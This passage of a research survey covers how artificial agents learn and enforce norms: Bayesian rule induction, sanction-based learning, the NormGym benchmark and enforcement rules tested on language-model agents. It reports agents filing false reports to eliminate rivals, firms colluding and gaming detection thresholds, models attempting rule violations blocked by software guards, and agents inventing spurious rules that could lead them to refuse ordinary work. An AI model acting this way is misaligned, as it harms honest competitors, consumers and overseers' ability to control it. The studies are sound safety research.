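An agent can learn norms without ever seeing a sanction. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan use *Bayesian rule induction*, which treats every possible rule as a hypothesis and adjusts its probability as evidence comes in. Their learner works as follows:

1. It starts with the 68 candidate norms for the orchard and gives each a probability of 5%. This is the *prior*.
2. It watches what the other agents do. For each candidate norm, it plans on their behalf, assuming that they know the norm and follow it. From this plan, it calculates how likely the observed action was if the norm exists. This is the *likelihood*.
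3. It compares this with how likely the action was without the norm, and raises or lowers the norm's probability.
4. It complies with every norm whose probability has reached 95%.

Written out, the update for a norm ν after an action a is

P_new(ν) = P(a | ν) · P(ν) / [P(a | ν) · P(ν) + P(a | no ν) · (1 − P(ν))].

If an action is three times as likely when a norm exists as when it doesn't, seeing the action once raises an agent's belief in the norm from 5% to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.95), or about 14%.

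Two simplifications make this feasible. The learner assumes that everyone else already knows the norms. That is false if the others are learning too, but it saves the learner from guessing what each of them believes. The learner also updates its belief about each norm separately. Strictly, it should compare whole sets of norms, but 68 candidates can form 2^68 sets, about 3 × 10^20.

In the first of four experiments, the learner spent 300 steps with three experienced agents who practised five norms. Two were prohibitions (do not strip a patch, do not steal from another agent's land) and three were obligations (the farmer pays the cleaner, and the cleaner and a third agent, the "egalitarian", clean the river). In that time the learner came to believe in most of the norms. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan repeated the experiment 13 times.

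The learner did badly on the farmer's duty to pay, and its average belief in that norm ended at only 0.4. The farmer has to run after the cleaner to hand over apples, and the learner often took missing payments as a sign that there was no such norm. As Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan note, people regard many duties as binding even though they are hard to fulfil. A better learner would distinguish an agent that tries and fails from one that does not try.

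The Bayesian learner needs 300 steps, while agents that learn norms from sanctions by trial and error need millions, but it starts with a great deal of knowledge. It sees the whole orchard, has a model of how the orchard and the other agents behave, and is given a list of 68 candidate norms that includes the right ones. It cannot learn a norm that is missing from the list. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that a language model could supply the candidates.

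### Why the learner believed in norms that did not exist

Two measures describe the learner's mistakes. *Recall* is the share of the practised norms that it adopted, and *precision* is the share of its adopted norms that anyone practised. From these it is possible to estimate how many false norms it held at the end of a run:

| Norms in practice | Recall | Precision | Norms adopted (estimate) | False ones (estimate) |
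|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 10 | 9 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 14 | 11 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 13 | 9 |

The learner ended up with around ten false norms whether the other agents practised one norm or five, so much of the error must come from the orchard and the method rather than from confusion about the real norms. With five norms in practice, watching for longer raised recall from 0.25 after 75 steps to 0.83 by step 300 but lowered precision from 0.47 to 0.32.

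Some of the false norms were the "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions" mentioned earlier, such as the supposed ban on moving while the river is more than 55% polluted. Others came from updating each norm separately. Seven of the candidates oblige the cleaner to clean the river, at thresholds from 30% to 60% pollution. Suppose the learner sees the cleaner at work six times, always with pollution above 40%, and each sighting is three times as likely if the 30% norm, the 40% norm or both exist as if neither does. Updated separately, each norm's probability rises from 5% to about 97%, and the learner adopts both. If the learner updated them together, it would take into account that either norm alone could explain the sightings. Each probability would then rise to only about 51%, and the learner would adopt neither until it had seen what the cleaner does at 35%.

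Precision counts all these mistakes equally, though some matter much more than others. A cleaner that must act at 30% must also act at 40%, so also believing in the 40% norm doesn't change its behaviour. Believing in the ban on moving while the river is very dirty would be a serious mistake, because it would stop the agents when the river most needs cleaning.

### Passing norms on, and making them up

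The second experiment compared groups with and without the five norms. The third tested whether norms persist after the agents that know them are gone. Six agents lived in the orchard, two in each role, and three of them knew the norms at the start. Whenever an agent reached its maximum age, a newcomer with the same role and a 5% belief in every norm took its place.

The prohibition on picking apples from sparse patches survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Obligations did not reliably survive even when agents lived for 600 steps, and the groups eventually forgot all of them. One reason is that a prohibition applies to everyone, so a newcomer can learn it from five other agents, while an obligation applies to one role, so a newcomer can learn it from only one.

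The agents may also have forgotten obligations because of how they handled doubt. Each agent drew a set of norms at random according to its beliefs, followed it for 10 steps and then drew again, instead of applying the 95% threshold. A cleaner that is 16 steps from the river has to draw its obligation at least twice in a row to get there. If its belief is 80%, it succeeds at most 64% of the time. Otherwise it gives up, and the agents watching see a cleaner ignoring a dirty river. Their belief in the obligation falls, they give up more often, and the norm fades. The forgetting may therefore be due more to this method of drawing norms than to obligations in general.

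In the fourth experiment, three agents started with no norms. Each of the 68 candidate norms had a 5% chance of being drawn, so an agent's first draw contained 3.4 norms on average. When the other agents saw an agent acting on its norms, their belief in those norms rose, and they became more likely to draw the same ones. Chance behaviour turned into shared norms this way, without any punishment.

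The process does not favour useful norms. In about 6 of the 13 runs, for example, the group came to believe that nobody may move while facing east. The three most common norms each emerged in about 8 runs. (The paper prints this share as 0.61%, but one run is 7.7% of 13, so the figure must be a fraction.) One of them obliges the egalitarian to clean the river when it is more than 30% polluted. The other two forbid all movement when pollution exceeds 55% and 60% respectively.

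### Learning from punishment

The main finding of an older line of experiments, in which agents learn from sanctions, is that pointless norms can be useful. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022), learning agents foraged for berries, one kind of which was poisonous. The poison took effect only after a delay, so agents struggled to work out which berry had harmed them. When eating that berry was taboo, other agents punished the eater, and the group got better at avoiding it. Learning to comply depended on other agents having already learned to enforce the taboo.

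The researchers then added a second taboo, against a harmless berry. The group's overall reward went up, even though agents gave up good food and spent effort on punishing those who ate it. Köster and colleagues explain that enforcing a rule is a skill, and that the "silly rule" gives agents more practice at it, which helps them enforce the rule that matters. An ordinary game-theoretic model could not have produced this result, since its players know how to punish from the start.

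*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), an earlier paper on the same experiments, weighs the losses from punishment against the benefit of avoiding poison. Groups with a taboo on the poisonous berry did better overall in the middle stages of training. Their advantage was larger when groups were bigger, there were more types of berry, or the poison took longer to work. The benefit of a silly rule is therefore probably greatest while agents are still learning.

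In all these experiments, the designers specified in the software which berries were taboo. The agents learned to enforce and obey that classification, so the experiments do not show how a group could develop one by itself.

### A norm built from everyone's sanctions

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster et al., 2021) studies how agents can learn norms by observing when others punish and when they don't. In its environments, an agent can hit another with a beam. The first hit freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it. A second hit while the mark lasts takes 10 points from the target and removes it for another 25 steps. All agents can see each opportunity to use the beam, what the agent with that opportunity saw, and whether it fired. The paper compares this to a database in which self-driving cars record each time one driver honks at another.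 The agents share nothing else, so companies could keep their agents' rewards and policies private.

Vinitsky and colleagues call their agent design the *Classifier Norm Model*. Each agent does the following:

1. It trains a classifier on the public record. Given a scene, the classifier estimates the probability that somebody in the group would fire.
2. When it has an opportunity to fire, it consults the classifier.
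3. If it fires and the classifier's estimate is at least 0.5, it receives a small bonus. If it fires and the estimate is lower, it pays a penalty, in most experiments twice the bonus. Not firing has no effect on its reward.
4. It learns by reinforcement how to collect the most reward, counting berries, punishments, bonuses and penalties.

The bonus rewards agents for punishing behaviour that the group punishes, and the punishments discourage that behaviour. The group's early random behaviour contains a few accidental patterns, and the classifier turns them into a norm by rewarding all agents for repeating them. No designer chooses the norm.

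In one of the two test environments, sixteen agents grow red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the larger its share, so the group does best by planting a single colour. But half of the agents get double reward from red berries and the other half from green, and every agent would rather eat than plant. An agent takes on the colour it last planted and may turn grey when it eats, so others can see who has been working. The second environment is similar, but there are two kinds of pollution to clean, and apples grow only if the agents concentrate on one kind.

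Groups with the classifier did better than groups of ordinary learners in both environments. On average, more than half of their berries were of one colour, and they collected more reward even after subtracting the costs of punishment. They used the beam as often as ordinary learners in the berry game and more often in the cleaning game, so the improvement must have come from a change in whom they hit.

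The groups did not always settle on a good norm. In some runs the agents happened to plant blue early, the classifier learned to approve of it, and the group settled on blue, which no agent prefers. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents came to believe in the ban on facing east in much the same way, because whatever most agents happen to do at the start becomes evidence about what they ought to do.

Vinitsky and colleagues also varied the design:

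- When each agent learned only from sanctions that it saw itself, the group did better than ordinary learners but worse than with a public record.
- When the bonus and the penalty were equal and smaller than the value of an apple, the group did slightly worse, since an agent could now profit from firing on an innocent neighbour to get at an apple.
- When the classifier kept learning throughout training, the group's reward rose sharply and then collapsed. In the main experiments, the researchers had therefore stopped it from learning after 50 million steps.

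They could not establish why it collapsed, but they offer two explanations. Once punishment has suppressed a behaviour, the record contains no new examples of it, so the classifier may forget that it was forbidden, and the behaviour returns. Alternatively, agents that cooperate may get hit at random early on, and the classifier then learns that cooperating deserves punishment.

### Putting the norm in the environment

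A group that must infer its norm from scattered punishments can get it wrong. In *Altared Environments*, Trivedi, Chandak and colleagues (2024) add an *altar*, a feature of the simulated world that encodes which actions the group punishes. Agents can learn the norm from the altar, as people can from a notice board or a statute. Trivedi and colleagues compare simple, independent learners in mixed-motive games with and without the altar.

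The idea comes from a theory of law by Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast, which the Knight essay sets out. They try to explain why ordinary members of a group bother to punish, and how they all come to punish the same things, whereas most theories of norms focus on why agents comply. In their account, agents comply because they avoid what others reliably punish. In a small group, gossip and criticism may be enough to coordinate punishment. A larger group needs a *classification institution*, such as a court or a council, that everyone treats as the authority on what is punishable. The system is stable only if everyone shares a single classification that is clear and general and that does not change too much.

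*Normative Modules* (2024) applies this theory to agents that run on language models. It was part of a shift in the research from small neural networks that need millions of steps to models whose training already covers a lot about human rules. This makes it harder to test whether a model can learn a norm, because it may have already learned that norm in training.

### Reasoning about norms in language

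*NormGym* avoids this problem by using norms that no model could have met before. A newcomer enters a café, drawn on a grid, with 6 to 10 agents in it. It has to order or take a seat and then leave, while one of 50 hidden norms is in force. The norms fall into four families:

- **Access**, for example that everyone must leave by the left door.
- **Procedure**, for example that agents may move only on even-numbered turns.
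- **Coordination**, for example that the queue at the counter must zigzag.
- **Allocation**, for example that agents in orange shirts must sit at the top left.

The newcomer can break the norm at any time, and a red X appears for one step on any agent that does. Planning programs control the other agents. Most of these agents know the norm, but at least one does not, so the newcomer always has something to learn from. The newcomer has 200 steps to learn. At each step, a language-model agent states in words what it thinks the norm is and how confident it is. It then has to complete new tasks using its last stated belief, which it can no longer change. Some of these tasks take place in the same café and some in another setting, such as a library or a bank. The tasks are designed so that the shortest route always breaks the norm.

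The main score, *joint success*, is the share of test runs in which the newcomer reaches both of its goals without a single violation.

| Newcomer | Joint success, same café | Joint success, new setting | Goals reached, same café |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
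| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| Deep reinforcement learning (two versions) | 8.0–12.7% | 2.0% | 10.7–16.0% |
| Four small open-weight models | 0–3.3% | 0–4.0% | 3.0–49.7% |
| Planner that ignores norms | 0% | 0% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's score roughly doubles when someone tells it the norm, so its main difficulty is finding out what the norm is. Claude Opus 5 scored almost as well in the new settings as in the café, which suggests it learned rules and not just routes.

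The human result is a weaker benchmark than it seems because the table counts only the best attempt at each norm. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 norms, so each norm had about four attempts. The result shows that the tasks are solvable, but an average person would do worse.

The deep reinforcement learning baseline trained a separate network for each norm over a million steps, 5,000 times as many as the language models had. It lost 20 points for each violation and gained 10 for each goal. It learned to stand still on about 55% of steps, and it stood still throughout about a fifth of its test runs. Doing nothing was the safest way to obey, as it was for Neufeld's Pac-Man, which never left its starting position. Without the penalties for violations and collisions, the networks reached nearly all their goals in the café, but their joint success was still below 9%.

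### Language models learn from their own sanctions

The language models learned most in the first 50 steps. After that their beliefs hardly improved, even though they kept breaking the norm and seeing the X. A separate model rated each stated belief against the true norm. By its ratings, beliefs improved most after the learners' own violations, less after violations by others, and hardly at all after others complied. Human participants mostly said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

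In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that nobody may move within six cells of an agent from another group. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents made 173 such moves and none of them got an X. The model kept its belief until it received a penalty itself. A Bayesian learner would have given up the belief much earlier. Even if the norm only halved the probability of each such move, ten of them would cut the odds that the norm exists by a factor of about a thousand.

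Limited memory may be part of the reason, but the model also failed to use evidence it still had. Its input includes only its ten most recent steps, plus up to five earlier ones that involved a sanction, so most evidence from compliant behaviour soon drops out. Even so, 173 moves in 56 steps is about three per step, so about 30 contrary examples were still in its input at any moment.

Like Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner, the models also inferred too many norms. Claude Opus 5 often ended with four or more rules. Of the rules it stated, 43% were spurious, and another 29% repeated instructions from the prompt, such as to avoid collisions. In one run it correctly worked out how the queue bends, but added a nonexistent exit route and some nonexistent no-go areas. Such extra rules need not lower joint success, because an agent that avoids a harmless area can still complete its task. In a real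 workplace, though, such an agent might refuse to do things that everyone else does.

A model that merely copied the others would also pick up their habits. To test for this, the researchers took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved perfectly and gave all the other agents a habit unrelated to the norm, such as always leaving by the same door. The model still scored 100% on six and never named the habit as the norm. In one of the two cases where it did worse, it took the others' regular pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and right of way.

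Training helped only a little. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. They tried four kinds of training:

| Training task | Accuracy on the training task, before and after | Joint success on unseen norms |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the norm from a list | 16.6% → 47.0% | 3.9% |
| Choose a compliant action | 26.0% → 55.7% | 2.0% |
| Judge whether another agent's move breaks the norm | 53.4% → 79.9% | 0% |
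| Choose actions and judge others' moves | 39.7% → 70.2% | 13.7% |

The untrained model had a joint success of 0%. Learning to judge others helped only in combination with learning to act, and even then the model hardly changed its beliefs after seeing what happened to others. It became better at answering questions about norms but not much better at discovering them. Results from a 4-billion-parameter model are weak evidence about what training could do for a larger one.

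NormGym also tests only part of normative competence. The newcomer cannot sanction anyone, but the definition the researchers adopt includes learning when to sanction others. In Köster and colleagues' experiments, agents had to learn that skill first.

### What a newcomer needs from its surroundings

All these methods rely on the newcomer observing a lot. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner sees every action, and NormGym shows every agent's position and reports each sanction as soon as it happens. The Classifier Norm Model works from a single image, so it can learn only norms whose violation leaves a visible trace, like the colour of an agent that has not been planting. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest using short video clips instead. Many real violations leave no trace. A purchasing agent new to a company can see which vendors its colleagues used but probably not which orders led to a reprimand.

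Sanctions also have to reflect actual norm violations. In NormGym, the software issues them and never makes a mistake. In Vinitsky and colleagues' environments, agents fire at each other to win berries as well as to punish violations, so the early classifiers may have learned something as simple as "fire at anyone who might compete for a berry".

Robberies can slow learning by making punishment harder to recognise. Suppose agents that pick the last apple get hit 60% of the time if a norm forbids it, and 10% of the time if there is no such norm and the hits are robberies. Each hit is then six times as likely with the norm, and a newcomer needs to see four hits to go from 5% to 95% confidence that the norm exists. If robberies are more common and agents get hit 30% of the time without the norm, each hit is only twice as likely with it, and the newcomer needs to see nine. Agents may also have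 a reason to sanction the innocent deliberately when they can have each other removed by filing reports, as in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*.

Finally, the newcomer needs to see violations, because the better a community complies, the fewer sanctions there are to learn from. To solve this, NormGym includes an agent that does not know the norm. A Bayesian learner can also learn from compliance, but only when it can tell that the others were tempted to do something else. Learning from an altar does not require violations, provided that someone keeps the altar up to date. Vinitsky and colleagues froze the classifier, which preserves the norm after violations have stopped, but agents with a frozen classifier cannot learn that the norm has changed.

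## Which enforcement rules hold up when agents act strategically?

Agents that can trigger sanctions may use them against competitors, so a rule that works among honest agents can fail among strategic ones. Researchers test which rules hold up by keeping the agents and their task the same and changing only the rules.

### False reports

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Yaowen Ye and Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, simulate three settings in which language-model agents compete:

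- Marketing agents write social media posts about products and earn a point for each vote from 64 simulated users.
- Chatbot services answer the same request in pairs, and five simulated users choose the better answer.
- Fishing agents share a lake that starts with 3,000 fish and can collapse if they catch too many.

Each run lasts 15 rounds, with eight random seeds for each setup. Half of the agents behave badly. In some populations, these agents run on a model fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code. Earlier research found that such training makes models misbehave on unrelated tasks too. In other populations, a prompt tells the bad agents to win at all costs, and stronger versions hint at misusing reports or order the agents to do so.

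Any agent can report another for breaking a norm. Under the simplest rule, the platform removes every reported agent. With the fine-tuned models, this rule removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones in the marketing and chatbot settings. The bad agents filed false reports against competitors, although nobody had trained or told them to. Some wrote in their reasoning that they wanted to eliminate rivals.

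In the fishery, the fine-tuned bad agents mostly reported real offenders. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that this is because a fishing agent loses most to neighbours that overharvest, whereas a marketing agent gains from the removal of any competitor, honest or not. Even selfish agents may therefore report accurately if the offences hurt them. But agents prompted to win at all costs made false reports that removed most of the fishing agents within three rounds.

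### Scoring the reporters

Ye and Steinhardt then tried four other rules, each meant to fix a weakness in the one before:

1. A small language model checks the accused agent's recent actions, and the platform removes the agent only if the check confirms a violation. A false report still costs its author nothing, so a bad agent can file another one in the next round.
2. The platform also removes the reporter if the check rejects its report. This deters false reports but treats an honest mistake like a deliberate lie.
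3. Each reporter has a reliability score instead, and reports from unreliable agents count for less.
4. False reports lower the score by more than true ones raise it, and by more each time.

The score in the third rule is

ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f),

where v is the number of the agent's reports that the check confirmed and f the number it rejected. A new agent starts at 2/3. Each report adds its author's score to a running total for the accused, and the check takes place only when the total reaches 2/3. One report from a new agent is therefore enough. After a false report, that agent's score falls to 2/4 = 0.5, and its next accusation leads to a check only if other reports bring the total up to 2/3. After each check, the platform updates the scores of all the agents that contributed and sets the total back to zero.

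An agent can exploit this score by mixing true and false reports. If half of its reports are true, its score settles at 0.5, however many innocent agents it accuses. Counting every false report k times makes the score settle at a lower level, but it still settles. Under the fourth rule, the first false report therefore counts k times, the next one 2k times, then 3k times, and so on. With k = 3, the scores are:

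| How false reports count | After 1 false report | After 3 false reports | After 10 true and 10 false | Long run, half of reports false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once each | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Three times each | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| 3, 6, 9 times and so on | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0 |

To compare the rules, Ye and Steinhardt tracked the shares of good and bad agents that each rule removed over successive rounds. They combined these shares into one number, where 1 means the rule does no better than random removal and higher is better. The table gives the results for two of the four kinds of bad agent.

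| Rule | Fine-tuned: marketing | Fine-tuned: chatbots | Fine-tuned: fishery | Ordered to abuse reports: marketing | Ordered to abuse reports: chatbots | Ordered to abuse reports: fishery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Check first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Check, and remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
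| Reliability score | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
| Score with rising penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

The score with rising penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and bad agent. In the main comparison, it removed the same share of bad agents as the simplest rule but half as many good agents. In 8 of the 12 combinations, it also needed less checking than the rule that checks every report.

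Removing false reporters worked best when the bad agents had orders to abuse the system, because they filed so many false reports that the rule soon removed them. But it also produced the worst result of all, 0.72 among the fine-tuned chatbots, because honest agents and the checking model both make mistakes. Ye and Steinhardt recommend the rising penalties to designers who do not know what kind of bad agent to expect.

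Because the penalties keep rising, the score of an agent that keeps making some false reports will eventually fall, however accurate the agent is, but 15 rounds are too short to show this. An agent with 90 true reports and 10 false ones has a score of 0.36, and one with 900 and 100 has 0.06, although both are right 90% of the time. A platform that runs for months would end up ignoring its busiest honest reporters unless it let old mistakes expire. The score also works only if identities last, since an agent that can return under a new name starts again at 2/3. A false report never removes the agent that made it, so bad agents leave only when another agent reports them. Ye and Steinhardt always made half the population well behaved, so the results do not show how many honest reporters the rule needs. They also did not test attacks on the checking model.

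### A market with a governance graph

Pierucci and colleagues tested their governance graph in a simulated *Cournot market*, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms run by language models each make two goods, without communicating. The experiment replicates earlier work by Lin and colleagues, in which such firms learned to divide the market.

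The earlier study's parameters show why they would. The price of each good is 100 minus half the total quantity of that good, and each firm can make one good for 40 a unit and the other for 50. If each firm responds optimally to the other, it makes about 47 units of its cheaper good and 27 of its more expensive one, and earns about 1,444 per round. If each makes only its cheaper good, 60 units of it, it earns 1,800. Buyers then get 60 units of each good at a price of 70, instead of about 73 units at about 63.

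Pierucci and colleagues measure collusion in two ways. *Concentration*, the sum of the firms' squared market shares in a good, is 0.54 in the competitive outcome and 1 when one firm sells all of that good. *Specialisation*, the standard deviation of a firm's quantities across the two goods divided by their average, is 0.27 in the competitive outcome and 1 when the firm makes only one good. The excess of each measure is its relative increase over the competitive value, so a complete division of the market has an excess concentration of 0.86 and an excess specialisation of 2.67.

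The experiment compares three regimes. In one, the firms simply maximise profit. In another, their prompts also contain a written ban on collusion. In the third, they are subject to the governance graph, a public file that lists every status a firm can have and every permitted move between statuses. In each round:

1. A program called the Oracle examines the public record for signs of collusion, such as firms changing output in step, one firm dominating a good, or a firm specialising. It uses fixed thresholds and no language model.
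2. If the record crosses a threshold, the Oracle opens a case.
3. Another program, the Controller, moves the firm to its next status, but only if the graph contains that move. The ladder runs from Active to Warning, Fined and Suspended.
4. A warning costs nothing. Fines take 35%, then 75%, then 100% of the firm's profit for the round, and at least $200. A suspended firm produces nothing for a fixed period, for example five rounds.
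5. Sanctions expire, and a firm can earn credits that reduce its fines if the market recovers for two rounds in a row.
6. The Controller logs each step, and every firm's prompt includes a notice with its status and how to improve it.

The software changes a firm's output only by suspending the firm, so this is mostly enforcement rather than regimentation. Even the lowest fine would take 630 of a colluding firm's 1,800, so dividing the market is a losing strategy if the firm expects to pay that fine in more than about 56% of rounds.

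Pierucci and colleagues ran each regime 90 times, with three models playing against themselves and against each other. They sorted the runs into tiers according to the two excess measures:

| Tier | Excess specialisation or excess concentration | No governance | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, mild | anything above 0 | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
| 2, moderate | above 0.25 or above 0.15 | 17.8% | 20.0% | 27.8% |
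| 3, strong | above 0.75 or above 0.50 | 21.1% | 24.4% | 18.9% |
| 4, severe | above 1.50 or above 0.80 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

(A run also counts as strong or severe at somewhat lower values if both measures are high.)

The average tier was 3.10 without governance, 3.02 with the written ban and 1.82 with the graph. The ban lowered the average tier of Grok-4 Fast from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised that of GPT-5 Mini from 2.93 to 3.60. The graph lowered the tier in all six pairings of models, and did so through frequent sanctions. Across the 90 runs, the Controller issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and only nine runs had no sanctions.

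The drop in collusion is probably real, but its size is harder to judge. The Controller fines firms when the Oracle detects signs such as concentration and specialisation, and the same two measures define the tiers. A firm could therefore avoid fines by making a little more of its expensive good while both firms kept prices high. Pierucci and colleagues list such gaming of thresholds as a limitation. Profits fell by about 16%, but the fines caused some of that fall, which makes it weaker evidence of lower prices. The three regimes also differ in information, since only firms under the graph received a notice every round on how they were doing.

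### When a written rule is enough

A written rule can work much better than it did in the Cournot market. Abdullah X (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, gave a language model a restricted file and had it choose who should work on it. A specialist at another organisation brought the highest payoff, 10 points, but the model was allowed to use that specialist only with approval, which reduced the payoff to 9. The payoff for keeping the work in-house varied from 10 to 2. X ran 384 episodes under each of six regimes, using four models.

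| Regime | Violations | Tasks completed within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 12.0% | 86.5% |
| Short written rule | 7.0% | 90.9% |
| Detailed written rule | 0% | 95.1% |
| Detailed rule plus the file's original permissions | 1.8% | 93.5% |
| Software guard that checks the file's current label | 5.7% | 93.2% |
| Software guard that checks the file's original restriction | 0% | 95.6% |

The detailed rule and the better guard both prevented every violation. The models never tried to break the detailed rule. They attempted violations in 51 episodes with the better guard, which blocked every attempt, and in 44 of those episodes the model then finished the task properly. The weaker guard failed only when the file's label no longer matched its original restriction. Zero violations in 384 episodes is still compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 1%.

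The result probably differs from the Cournot result because of what the rules required. X's detailed rule states exactly which transfers it forbids and names a lawful alternative that pays 9 instead of 10. The ban on collusion required firms to give up about a fifth of their profit in every round, with nothing in return. X's model also did not depend on a rival's restraint. The comparison does not prove that text is as good as software, because the detailed prompt and the guards also gave the model different information, as X acknowledges.

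X also tested whether knowing about a limit that agents cannot break changes what they request. Four agents shared 100 units of computing power, and the software cut every request to at most 30. When the agents did not know this number, those that needed less than 30 asked for exactly 30 in 2 of 512 requests. When the prompt mentioned it, they asked for exactly 30 23 times. Adding an instruction to request only what the task needed brought this back to zero. The effect is small, but it means that even a regimented norm can change what agents request.

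### Who bears the loss when a group fails

Many systems have a rule for what happens when a group of agents misses its target, such as which agent loses its budget or gets shut down. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) varies only this rule. Three agents hold 12 units between them and have three rounds to pay a required amount into a fund. Chen prompts them to survive and become the richest. If the fund is still short after a round, the rule determines who is eliminated. If it is short at the end, all remaining agents are eliminated. Chen tested seven models on 228 combinations of starting wealth and required amount, for a total of 33,924 games. The table gives the average share of agents eliminated.

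| Model | Nobody leaves until the end | Random agent leaves | Group votes | Poorest leaves | Richest leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41% | 16% | 18% | 48% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23% | 40% | 76% | 71% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0% | 15% | 32% | 34% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0% | 13% | 13% | 16% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0% | 9% | 8% | 15% | 22% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 18% | 35% | 19% | 42% |
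| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 21% | 47% | 46% | 58% |

Changing the rule changed losses by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model, and no rule was best for all models. Removing the richest agent was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro but the most dangerous for four other models. Removing the poorest agent was not clearly the safest rule for any model in any of the 228 situations.

Removing the poorest agent discourages contributions. Suppose three agents have 1, 5 and 6 units and need 10 in total. If nobody contributes in the first round, the agent with 1 unit is removed, and the other two can still reach 10 together. Contributing early also makes an agent poorer, which puts it at risk of being removed next. Removal under this rule is not a sanction in the normative sense, because it depends on what an agent owns and not on what it did. Chen did not test a rule that removes whoever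 contributed least, which would have protected contributors.

Chen then changed the wording of the rule for GPT-5.1. In a single-round game, the poorest agent lost out 81% of the time when the prompt said that the poorest would leave, and 22% when it did not say who would, although the payoffs were the same. Leaving out the target also raised first-round payments from 29% to 129% of the required amount. It helped less in three-round games, where the poorest agent lost out 65% of the time, compared with 87% when the prompt named the target, because the agents saw who left first and worked out the rule. The rate was still 68% when a cooperative goal replaced the instruction to become the richest.

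The game is artificial, with three agents, no communication and elimination as the only loss. The result is most relevant to rules that pick a victim by a visible trait, such as shutting down the agent with the smallest budget. A designer who wants newcomers to be able to learn the rules can publish which behaviour leads to a loss without announcing in advance which agent will bear it.

### Rules that agents make for themselves

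Agents can also write and enforce their own rules. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, had groups of language-model agents fish from a shared lake without telling them how their actions affect their payoffs. In each round, the agents do four things:

1. They choose how much effort to put into fishing.
2. They see what a few others did and may punish one of them at a cost to themselves.
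3. They see how well others are doing and can learn from them.
4. Each proposes a norm in a sentence or so, and the group votes. The winning norm appears in everybody's prompt in the next round.

A run ends when the fish run out, when the first agent starves, or after 50 rounds. To see what kept groups going, Gupta and colleagues removed learning from others, voting, or both. Groups with neither lasted 16.2 rounds on average, compared with an overall average of 21.0. Groups that only learned from others lasted 17.6 rounds, and groups that only voted lasted 27.1. Voting alone worked best for groups whose agents started out selfish (38.2 rounds), perhaps because the agents could not imitate whoever had caught the most that day.

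Voting did not help every model. With only the vote, GPT-4o groups lasted about 17 rounds, while groups of the other models tested lasted about 32. Punishment stayed in place throughout these comparisons, so they do not measure how much it contributed. The evidence for punishment comes from a preliminary test with simple rule-following agents. Their cooperation collapsed faster when the researchers switched punishment off after 15 rounds.

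Restraint could also be a mistake. When the fish grew back quickly, some groups of smaller models that started with altruistic norms voted for norms suited to a less productive lake, caught too little and starved.

Language models may also be reluctant to vote for sanctions. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents that wrote their rules by discussion mostly avoided punishing their own members, whereas an outside program that searched through many rules arrived at peer punishment. One of its rules told agents to spend a token on punishing anyone who had contributed less than 10. One of the discussing groups adopted a minimum contribution to be deducted automatically, which the simulation had no way to do. But the small models in Bin Tareaf's experiments used peer punishment so much that contributions fell.

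### Regulators that learn

A designer can train a separate agent to set a rule instead of writing it or leaving it to the agents in the game. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) explains that this approach, called *deep mechanism design*, uses reinforcement learning to search for policies that are hard to work out by hand. The learning agent acts as a planner outside the game.

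In *Exploring the effects of punishment severity and norm update frequency*, Cheang, José and Sichman trained such a regulator for five learning players who share a resource. The players take turns consuming up to 1,500 units each from a stock of at most 50,000. The stock grows fastest when it is half full, by 3,750 units per round of five turns, so the players do best in the long run if each takes about 750 per turn. At regular intervals, the regulator observes the stock and how sustainable recent consumption has been, then adjusts a consumption limit and the fine for exceeding it. Its reward is the players' total consumption.

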